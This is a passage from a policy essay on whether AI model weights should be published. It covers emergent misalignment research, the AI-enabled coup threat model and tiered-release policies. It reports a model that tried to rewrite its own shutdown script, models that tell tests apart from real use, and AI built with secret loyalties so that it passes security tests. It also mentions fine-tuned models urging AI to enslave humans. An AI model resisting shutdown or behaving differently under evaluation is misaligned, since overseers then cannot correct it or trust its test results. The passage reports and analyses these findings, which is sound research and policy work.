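The comparison holds much better for faults that hurt a model's own users. If a model writes insecure code or gives wrong medical doses, outsiders can report the problem and users will want the corrected version. It also holds for the ordinary software around a model. The intruders entered Hugging Face through two flaws in its code for processing datasets, and the company closed both. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched a group of companies to develop open security tools, which developers can also patch. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* describes several, including a framework for testing and tracing what AI agents do, and a file format that stores weights without allowing hidden code to run.

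Publishing a model's weights also makes buyers less dependent on its supplier, because they can hire someone else to maintain or adapt it. CSIS compares closed models with military equipment that only its maker can service. In a helicopter programme worth nearly $70 billion, the US Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because it did not fully meet the Army's requirements for open designs, and chose a company that provided all the technical data needed for maintenance.

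### Safety research that needs the weights

Outside researchers most need a model's weights when they study what happens inside it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humans. The team found the effect both in an open-weight Qwen model and in GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, so discovering the problem did not strictly require published weights.

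Explaining it did require access to a model's internals. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues followed up in June 2025 with *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They gave an open-weight Qwen model the same kind of harmful fine-tuning and compared its internal activity when it answered well and badly. The difference was consistent, and they could represent it as a direction in the model's internal space. Suppressing that direction largely removed the bad behaviour, even in versions fine-tuned on different data.

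*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, used a similar method to find patterns associated with flattery, made-up facts and malice. The researchers could then watch for these traits as a model ran, and could identify training data likely to strengthen them before a model was trained on it. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, but they ran the experiments on open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, so other people can repeat the work. Repeating work on a closed model is harder because the developer can change or retire the model. CSIS notes that closed models' performance has drifted over time, and that diagnosing a failure often requires access to the weights.

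These studies support publishing some models, but not necessarily the strongest ones. The models that Soligo's and Chen's teams used had at most tens of billions of parameters, a small fraction of Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Small models are cheaper to experiment on and less dangerous, but findings from them may not apply to larger systems. Companies can give researchers private access to their best models, but they then choose who can look for problems.

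### Open teaching and code

Howard has probably done as much as anyone to teach AI openly. He co-wrote a textbook that promises "AI Applications Without a PhD" and a free software library for training models. His free course, *Practical Deep Learning*, had over 5 million views when he wrote *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024), a comment opposing a Californian bill. He supports openness because broad participation brings in more kinds of expertise. He asks readers to imagine the world's best specialists in computer security and biological weapons all studying AI safety with full access to the models, instead of a few employees at one company.

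Howard goes further than most supporters of open weights by arguing that the use of AI to improve AI should itself be opened up. In a June 2026 thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that people should "open it up and democratize it".

Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, has favoured a decentralised AI ecosystem as a way to reduce the systemic risks of centralisation, according to a podcast summary, Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*. He also started Stanford's CS231n course and later made the *Zero-to-Hero* lesson series, as he recalled in a post quoted by Willison (2024). When he founded an education company in 2024, he said its success would make it "easy for anyone to learn anything", according to VentureBeat, which is an argument for education in general rather than a claim about safety.

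Teaching AI skills plausibly makes people safer, because a person who checks a hospital's AI system for faults needs to know how training works. A person who fine-tunes a model for fraud needs the same knowledge, and a course cannot easily teach it only to the first. But legitimate employers also want these skills, and presumably far more students want a job than plan a crime. The view count is weak evidence for this, because it does not show how many of Howard's viewers studied the material or went on to work in safety or security.

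Free code and models also allow people who could not pay to build their own to take part. In 2023 Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million, far beyond the budgets of most university departments. A department with a few GPUs can still study a smaller published model, using free tools such as PyTorch. Countries can adapt a published model to their own languages, as Singapore did with Qwen, though a poorer country might struggle to pay for the hardware. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a few private companies deciding who can work on the most advanced systems. But he takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and calls for a well-funded research commons rather than "openness at all costs".

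### Attackers get the same models

The letter's signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They argue that prohibition would still be the wrong response, because defenders need the models too.

Amodei replied three days later on Anthropic's website. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control, and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning them. But he disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where he fears, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, that attackers would move much faster than defenders.

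Neither side has shown that its claim holds generally. A release helps defenders only if they lacked something as good, and many of them can already buy access to better closed models. Attackers whom those services refuse may gain more from the release. But the closed services also refused Hugging Face, and the attack came from a closed developer's models. A company that finds a flaw in its own software can sometimes fix it within days, while a vaccine takes longer to produce. Openness could therefore help defenders in parts of computer security but help attackers more in biology.

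Some people accept much of Amodei's concern but still oppose restrictions. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, agrees that open weights create special safety problems. But he expects a US prohibition to leave the world using Chinese models, some of them more dangerous. He wants the government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying American open-weight models that meet standards for performance and safety. This could give ordinary users a safer choice, but an attacker could still pick a less safe model.

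Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* offers a reason to wait before restricting anything. The post predicts that AI will make terrorists slightly more effective before making them vastly more effective, so a small attack would probably come first and frighten governments into acting. It concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack might never happen. Even if one did, a ban would come too late for the model used in the attack and any better ones published by then.

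## The case that governments and a few companies are the greater danger

Two other camps think governments and large companies are a greater danger than small groups, because governments and large companies already have the money, computing power and authority that small groups lack. Governments have also killed far more people than terrorists have. One camp mainly fears authoritarian states and wants to stop them from taking the lead in AI. The other fears that a company or government at home will gain control over everyone else, and wants more people to have access to capable models.

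### Authoritarian states

Dario Amodei warned in January 2026 about a "disturbed loner" with a virologist's abilities, but he considers authoritarian governments a greater danger. In a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026, he wrote that his primary national security concern is that such governments will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable of these governments, but not the only one to worry about. His secondary concern is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, together with models that have serious alignment problems, which act against their developers' intentions.

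*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical essay, describes easy access to biological weapons as the threat that worries Amodei most. That is compatible with this ranking if he considers biological weapons the worst kind of misuse but not the worst danger overall. He writes that he has held both concerns for many years, so the ranking may not be a change of mind.

Amodei's main concern does not depend on whether a model has open weights. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army, for drones, and to its Ministry of State Security, for surveillance. Limits on publication would not affect such a model, and outside researchers could not examine it.

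Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to object to. AI could also infer every citizen's private thoughts from widely available data. A government with both tools might find its opponents before they could organise, leaving nobody able to remove it.

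The argument is weaker as a claim about danger to other countries. A government can repress its own people without being aggressive abroad, so Chinese surveillance does not show that China would use better AI for conquest. But permanent dictatorship over more than a billion people would be a catastrophe even if it stayed within China's borders. The argument also assumes that American leadership would be safer, which Amodei does not take for granted. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), his January essay supported new laws to protect civil liberties in democracies and a very cautious approach to autonomous weapons.

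### Amodei's three measures

Amodei's main remedy is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips itself, and more computing power generally produces a more capable model. He therefore thinks Chinese developers cannot overtake American ones without American chips. He also expects the restrictions to reduce misuse indirectly, by slowing the development of models outside US jurisdiction.

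He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it partly defeats the chip controls. He thinks it can bring Chinese models within a few months of the best American ones, but not past them. Many of the companies involved publish their weights, but he considers this far less important than their backing from a state that wants to overtake the United States.

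Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release to reduce misuse. In his June essay, he proposes that qualified third parties test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate the other three. Testing would have to be global to work. Amodei thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since an attack could harm China too.

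Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. If the law stopped a hospital in Ohio from running Kimi K3, a terrorist could still download it. Nor would a ban stop the Chinese army from using a secret model. Amodei's argument is strong on deliberate misuse but does not fully cover alignment problems, which he includes in the same threat. A badly behaved model could harm a business without any attacker. A ban would reduce that risk, but testing models from any country would address it more directly.

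### Whether this position serves Anthropic's business

After Anthropic declined to sign the industry letter, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Sacks calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He thinks Anthropic wants rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026).

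Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that Anthropic would ban everything that makes open models good. He sees distillation as learning from another model, not theft, and points out that Anthropic itself trained on other people's work and paid a large settlement over pirated books. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic also has a stake in national security work. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes a US defence contract worth up to $200 million.

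Amodei acknowledges that a ban on open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this "has never been my goal". In August he added that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), in *分散还是集中？*, gives the example of California's SB 53, a law Anthropic supported that has exemptions for developers with low revenue or training costs.

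Amodei's opposition to the ban is some evidence against the simplest form of the charge, because a company that cared only about eliminating cheap rivals would have supported it. But all three of his measures could help Anthropic. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation makes its models harder to imitate. Testing would burden Anthropic too, but a rich company can afford it more easily. The exemptions for small developers would not help a company that wants to publish a model as strong as Anthropic's. Its model could fail a test that Anthropic's passes if testers judge it by what people can do after removing its safeguards. That might still be the right result, because users can remove the safeguards from a published model. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to have someone else design and run the tests.

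### Concentrated control at home

Howard's 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* opposes proposals to license the development of advanced models. Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made incapable of harm, so a government that wants to prevent all misuse has to deny people direct access and let them use only a restricted service. Employees of the company running the service would still have the full model. They could fine-tune it, study its internals and use it to build the next one, so their advantage would grow.

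Howard expects that if AI became extremely powerful, anyone who wanted money or power would try to get the full model. Some would steal it or bribe an employee, and others would seek jobs at the company or the agency that regulates it. Large companies and most governments could pay to train their own. Licensing would therefore mainly exclude law-abiding people with little money, leaving them without the means to defend themselves. Whoever controlled the models people get their information from could also influence what those people believe. On this view, limiting publication would give a few people overwhelming power, which is the danger it is supposed to prevent.

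Howard thinks this could be impossible to reverse, because people who profit from a bad policy defend it, and extreme differences in power have historically ended in violence. He would regulate harmful uses instead of development. People who misuse a model would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass safety checks first.

Howard argued that society had time to learn before regulating, and cited a forecast that gave transformative AI less than a 1% chance by 2043. Three years later, Amodei wrote that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies. Such fast progress weakens Howard's argument for waiting but strengthens his warning about unequal access, which matters most if AI is very powerful. Another weakness in his case is that liability does little to stop someone willing to die in an attack.

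*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains more precisely how a few people could seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup normally needs many supporters, any of whom can refuse or warn others. Leaders could avoid depending on them by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. The head of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into the AI that controls military robots, so that the robots pass security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking.

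Davidson and his co-authors want developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse by their own leaders, and share their best systems with several independent parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures would spread control without making every model public.

Amodei agrees with much of this argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January essay as calling AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres and could manipulate their millions of users. In his June essay, he proposes making the use of autonomous weapons accountable to courts and legislatures as well as commanders.

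Others are more concerned with the power companies and governments already have. The AI Now Institute's *Executive Summary Artificial Power* asks whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, and treats the usefulness of ChatGPT as a distraction. Konwinski describes how researchers criticised Anthropic for changing a model's behaviour without telling users. Anthropic reversed course, but Konwinski objects that it had assumed the decision was its to make.

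Foreign governments have a similar worry about the United States. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop, found that when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable, the main international reaction was alarm at an American "kill switch". Many countries worry more about depending on the United States than about catastrophic misuse, which seems remote to them. The memo suggests that this could change if widely available models caused serious harm across borders.

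### How far publication spreads power

Sacks writes that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". Amodei calls this a false choice. According to Yicai, he argues that fair procedures can protect people from concentrated power, as courts protect the weak better than vigilantes do. He also argues that open weights move power to whoever has the most chips.

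Computing power limits what publication can achieve. One copy of Kimi K3 needs about twenty H100 chips, so a university department with twenty chips can run one copy, while an organisation with 100,000 can run about 5,000. Both have the same weights, but the larger organisation can do far more work with them. Publication therefore reduces dependence on a supplier more than it reduces inequality in computing power.

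Open publication also covers only the models that developers choose to release. Protecting the right to release weights would not make a company release its best model, or show outsiders what its leaders do with that model internally. Someone who mainly fears a coup therefore needs audits and shared access even if open publication continues.

### Comparing the threats

The three threats differ in ways that affect which policies can work.

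| | Small groups | Hostile states | Concentrated control at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Possibly thousands, mostly unknown | A few governments | A few companies and senior officials |
| Resources | Little money; published models and rented computing | Armies, intelligence services, national industries | The best models, data centres, possibly the state's own forces |
| Restraints | Police, lack of skill and materials; deterrence often fails | Retaliation and sanctions from abroad, but few limits at home | Courts, elections, the press, competitors, staff who refuse |
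| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent, but society can recover from most attacks | Repression could become permanent | Reversible while courts and elections work, perhaps not after a coup |
| Preferred policy | Withhold the most dangerous models | Restrict chips and distillation | Spread access and oversee those in control |

A few actors can pose as much risk as a large number. Under the formula used earlier for small groups, 100,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster produce a total risk of about 9.5%. Ten governments or companies with a 1% chance each produce almost the same risk. These numbers are only illustrations. The two cases call for different remedies, because ten known organisations can be inspected, threatened or bargained with individually, although they also have the resources to resist, while the practical way to reduce the risk from 100,000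 unknown people is to limit what they can obtain.

Policies against one threat can worsen another. If a new model gives expert help with virology, someone who mainly fears terrorists would keep the weights private, but that leaves the developer with exclusive use of a powerful system. Publishing the weights would end that exclusivity but also give the model to terrorists and hostile governments. Chip controls slow a rival state but increase the share of the world's computing held by American companies and their allies. Mandatory testing could stop a dangerous release, but it also gives officials a power they could use against a company they dislike. Amodei would therefore limit that power to specified risks and add protections against political favouritism.

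Sharing the model privately with independent testers, courts and legislators would avoid part of this conflict, because they could examine it without the weights becoming public. But that would do little for the startups, universities and foreign governments that want a model nobody can take away from them. It would also fail to stop a coup if the plotters controlled the institutions meant to check them.

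## The case for testing first and releasing by degree of risk

Many people want each capable model to be tested before its developer publishes it, and the weights to go to everyone, a limited group or nobody, depending on the results. They value openness but accept that a few releases could be disastrous. To apply this approach, a developer has to estimate how much danger a particular release adds.

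### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what people can already do with closed models, web search and other tools. A model that repeats alarming facts about a virus adds very little danger if those facts are already on Wikipedia.

Their method has six steps. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. She then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences society already has. After that, she looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. She considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and finally states her assumptions and uncertainties.

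Kapoor and colleagues apply this to fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent. The threat comes mostly from individuals and online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures. Before open models, people already made such images with Photoshop, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Social media platforms can remove these images, and a nonprofit coordinates removal across platforms.

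Open image models still made the problem much worse. Anyone can fine-tune one to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, people with no technical skill can use it. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading, although platforms can act against versions built for abuse. Safeguards on future models would not affect the models people already have. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the marginal risk is considerable.

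Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about using AI to find flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use AI to fix their own systems, and in early 2024 they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. But according to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the American developer Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks without human guidance. This shows how quickly the assumptions behind an estimate can go out of date, though it does not show that open models have added much risk, because Mythos is a closed model.

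The test result also depends on which models are used for comparison. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI compared gpt-oss's biological knowledge with that of other models before publishing it, and leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. If those models had not existed, the same release would have looked more dangerous.

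Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They think these six studies do not by themselves show an added risk, but are not necessarily wrong. They do not offer marginal risk as a complete rule for deciding on a release, because it leaves out benefits and unforeseen dangers.

### How small increases add up

A series of releases can be dangerous even if each one adds little risk. Suppose every new model raises the risk of some attack by 10% over the best model already public, and every developer considers a 10% increase acceptable. After eight releases the risk has more than doubled, and after 25 it is almost eleven times what it was, although no developer has broken its own rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the fable of a frog that fails to notice its water slowly heating.

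A fixed limit on total risk would eventually stop the series of releases. But if public models already exceed the limit, withholding another that is no stronger or easier to use achieves little, so developers need to consider the total risk as well as the latest increase. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers periodically review whether the accumulated increase in risk should change what they are willing to publish. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with the Chinese developer Z.ai.

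Tse and colleagues would set the limit lower for open weights than for an equally capable closed model, because the developer cannot rely on filters or account bans. They would also let the limit depend on how well society can withstand an attack, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year could become acceptable later if defences improve faster than attackers do.

### Using the delay to build defences

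In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues for concentrating on improving those defences. She agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that advanced AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, and that some will try. But she thinks trying to indefinitely stop such AI from spreading would fail and damage people's freedom.

Her reason is that reproducing what an older model could do becomes much cheaper over time, even as training the best model of the day becomes more expensive. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done only a couple of years later on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. A model good enough to help engineer smallpox stays dangerous as its price drops, and a government that can watch the few companies able to train the very best model cannot watch everyone who can run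 that one.

Toner asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. At first, governments could guard large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

She would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power and water companies rework their security, and put the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software. To guard against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner says she is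 not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Better testing and forecasting would give defenders earlier warning, and developers could delay open releases of new capabilities. She therefore supports some of the same delays as people who want to limit publication, but mainly because they give defenders time.

Toner acknowledges that this may not work. Several dangers could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in public hands much better at hacking. Defences might also take longer to build than the buffer lasts. Her argument does not cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which she is less hopeful about adapting to over time.

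### DeepSeek's release tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that makes the release of weights depend on tests. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but will require separate approvals for offering a model on its own servers and for publishing the weights. The document disappeared from DeepSeek's website the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which drew on a copy that users had saved. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has withdrawn the policy or is revising it.

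Before publishing weights, DeepSeek would test the model without the filters on its own servers, because downloaders would use it without them. In November, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, and loss of control includes a model copying or improving itself without human direction. In each domain, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones, then places it in one of three tiers.

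| Tier | Ability in the domain | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, testing without external filters, and approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | The same committee's approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

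The red lines mark risks that the company considers unacceptable. DeepSeek adapts them from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At L2, DeepSeek would prefer safeguards that keep working after release and would consider releasing the model in stages, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that scores 50 out of 100 in cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. In each of these domains, the best open-weight model scores 65 and the best closed model 80. In chemistry and biology, however, the new model scores 82, while the best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed one 80. Its average is 58, below the open-weight average of about 64, so a rule based on overall ability would let it through. Under DeepSeek's policy, it is L1 in three domains but L3 in chemistry and biology. DeepSeek could still offer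 it online if it passed the separate review for hosted access, but could not publish the weights without showing a safety margin. (The scores are invented, and DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical cut-offs.)

DeepSeek could also change the model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, its options include pausing the release, switching to another version or removing dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). If retraining lowered the chemistry and biology score to 70, the model would move to L2. If the score fell to 55, the model would be L1 in every domain.

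The tiers are relative, so the model's tier can also fall without any change to the model. If another company published weights that scored 85 in chemistry and biology, DeepSeek's original model, at 82, would drop from L3 to L1. This is partly sensible, because an attacker could download the stronger model instead. But it lets the least cautious developer raise the level at which DeepSeek's extra conditions apply. The unilateralist's curse, in which one mistaken developer is enough to cause a harmful release, would then affect later decisions too.

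DeepSeek partly addresses this. 程 reports that the company's risk estimates must record a model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk, and that it will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But only L2 and L3 trigger the red-line analysis, so a model could be exempt from it because a more dangerous one is already public.

The tiers correspond fairly closely to Toner's adaptation buffer. If DeepSeek publishes a model weaker than the best open-weight one, the buffer hardly changes. A stronger model shortens it, and a model that matches the best closed ones in a domain removes it there. DeepSeek's strictest condition therefore applies where defenders would otherwise lose all their remaining time to adapt. However, the comparison leaves out models that closed developers have not released, so defenders may have had more warning than the tier suggests.

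Outsiders would have trouble checking the most important decisions. DeepSeek says it will keep its testing teams independent of its release teams and explain each release in the model's public documentation. But the ethics committee consists of DeepSeek's own staff, with outside experts invited when necessary. DeepSeek also does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model.

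### Staged release and the burden of proof

Thinking Machines also compares its models with others, but it considers whether society is ready for them as well. Readiness means, for example, that organisations can fix their systems early and catch attacks in progress. The company would widen access in stages, through options such as a monitored API, fine-tuning on its own servers and access for approved defenders. At each stage it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare, but that every expansion of access also admits more people who might misuse them.

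The company applied part of this approach to its Inkling models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to see the worst they could do. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling would make an existing dangerous capability easier to use, for instance by being easy to customise. This usefully extends DeepSeek's comparison of abilities, because more attackers could use a slightly weaker model that runs on a laptop than a stronger one that does not.

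Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, put a heavier burden of proof on the developer. They would open a model only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be managed, and they want common standards rather than leaving each company to decide for itself. They note that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 model might pose a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but the public could not tell without a shared test.

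Their proposal gives government AI safety institutes a large role in setting risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Most models could remain fully open. For more dangerous ones, developers could limit downloads to researchers with verified credentials, as some medical databases do, or let researchers use a model in a "sandbox" without receiving its weights. Some future models might never be safe enough to open.

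Restricted downloads are the weakest of these options because one dishonest or careless researcher can leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. A sandbox avoids this by keeping the weights on the host's machines, but researchers then depend on the host and cannot run the model elsewhere.

Z.ai tried staged release with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues. It first let approved security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai co-wrote this account, so the account is better evidence that staged release is practical than that this release was safe.

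All of these schemes depend on tests that can miss what a model can do. Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Ordinary tests also give only a lower limit on what a model could do after someone modifies its weights. A bad result is therefore a stronger reason to delay a release than a good result is to proceed, especially when nobody can reverse the release.

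### Whether testing should be mandatory

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Thinking Machines adopted their rules voluntarily. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Governments could require testing instead, as Amodei proposes for the most capable models.

David Sacks objects that this would create "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He expects "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and thinks US companies would fall behind because China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He accepts that big chains can comply more easily, but thinks the rules still leave the public better off.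 He adds that China has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Amodei wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models".

Kahn's examples show that an industry can remain competitive under regulation, but not that AI testing would be quick. Inspectors know what an unsafe kitchen looks like, whereas researchers still disagree about how to test a model that anyone can modify. Even a month's wait would be a serious delay when the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones. The length of the queue would depend on how many models need testing and how many qualified testers there are. Amodei's computing-power threshold and his use of third-party testers should both help shorten it.

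China's labelling rules are a weak answer to Sacks, because they do not delay the release of a model that can help make weapons. DeepSeek's policy and Z.ai's staged release are better evidence that Chinese developers will accept some constraints, but neither company is required to continue them. If only American companies had to pass tests, Sacks would be right that testing handicaps them, and attackers could still download an untested Chinese model.

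## How far courses, papers and code lower the barrier to building a capable model

Rules for testing and releasing models affect only the developers who follow them, so they would not stop someone from privately building a dangerous model with a free course and published code. Free materials have made small models cheap to build, but these models are years behind the ones this dispute is about. How long individuals stay that far behind depends on how quickly training gets cheaper and how much of the necessary knowledge is public.

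### What one person can build today

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, a free program for building a chatbot from scratch. Goldman (2025) reported in *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?* that anyone with a single GPU server and about $100 could use it. The code covers every stage, from splitting text into tokens to a web page for talking to the finished model. The whole process took just under four hours on a rented server with eight H100 GPUs.

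The $100 chatbot was not very capable, and someone planning an attack would learn less from it than from a library. After fine-tuning, it answered about 32% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. It solved 8.5% of the short programming tasks in HumanEval and fewer than 5% of the school maths problems in GSM8K.

Later versions of nanochat are better and cheaper. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy estimated that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train. By January 2026, nanochat could beat it on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests, after 3.04 hours of training that cost about $73. An amateur can therefore now afford to build a model comparable to one that OpenAI hesitated to publish in 2019, although GPT-2 is now seven years old.

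Spending more can produce a more capable model. Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, describes building a model with 3.8 billion parameters in his evenings, inspired by nanochat. He trained it for 43 hours on eight rented B200 GPUs, a newer chip than the H100. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2 and 0.310 for a nanochat model that cost about the same. The $998 seems to cover only the training run, since he debugged on a separate gaming GPU.

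Stanford's course CS336, *Language Modeling from Scratch*, covers more of the work that developers do. Students turn raw copies of web pages into training data, filter it and remove duplicates. They also fine-tune models and train them to reason about maths problems. The materials are free online, and in June 2025 Stanford directed people studying at home to H100 GPUs that rented for about $2 to $3.30 an hour. Stanford still limits enrolment because computing for a whole class is expensive.

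The course also takes a lot of time. In *CS336*, an online discussion started by kristianpaul (2026), one learner with a decent grounding in the subject described spending several months of evenings and weekends on it, while skipping some of the most expensive tasks. The first two assignments alone took "a ton of thinking and debugging". Beginners can start with something easier. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026) presents a teaching library that runs on an ordinary processor, a single GPU or several GPUs in one machine, so a student can try training before paying for hardware.

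Large training runs are harder to learn from a course, because hardly anyone outside a well-funded organisation has thousands of GPUs to practise on. The teaching material is open to anyone. Hugging Face publishes free guides to large runs, and in Stanford's *CS25* seminar series, Nouamane Tazi of Hugging Face lectured on dividing one run among thousands of GPUs and on the instability that mixture-of-experts designs can cause at that scale.

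### How much computing a model takes

A simple rule estimates the computing needed to train a model. For each token of text, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For N parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

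In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters active for each token. The rule covers the main training run but not later fine-tuning or failed attempts.

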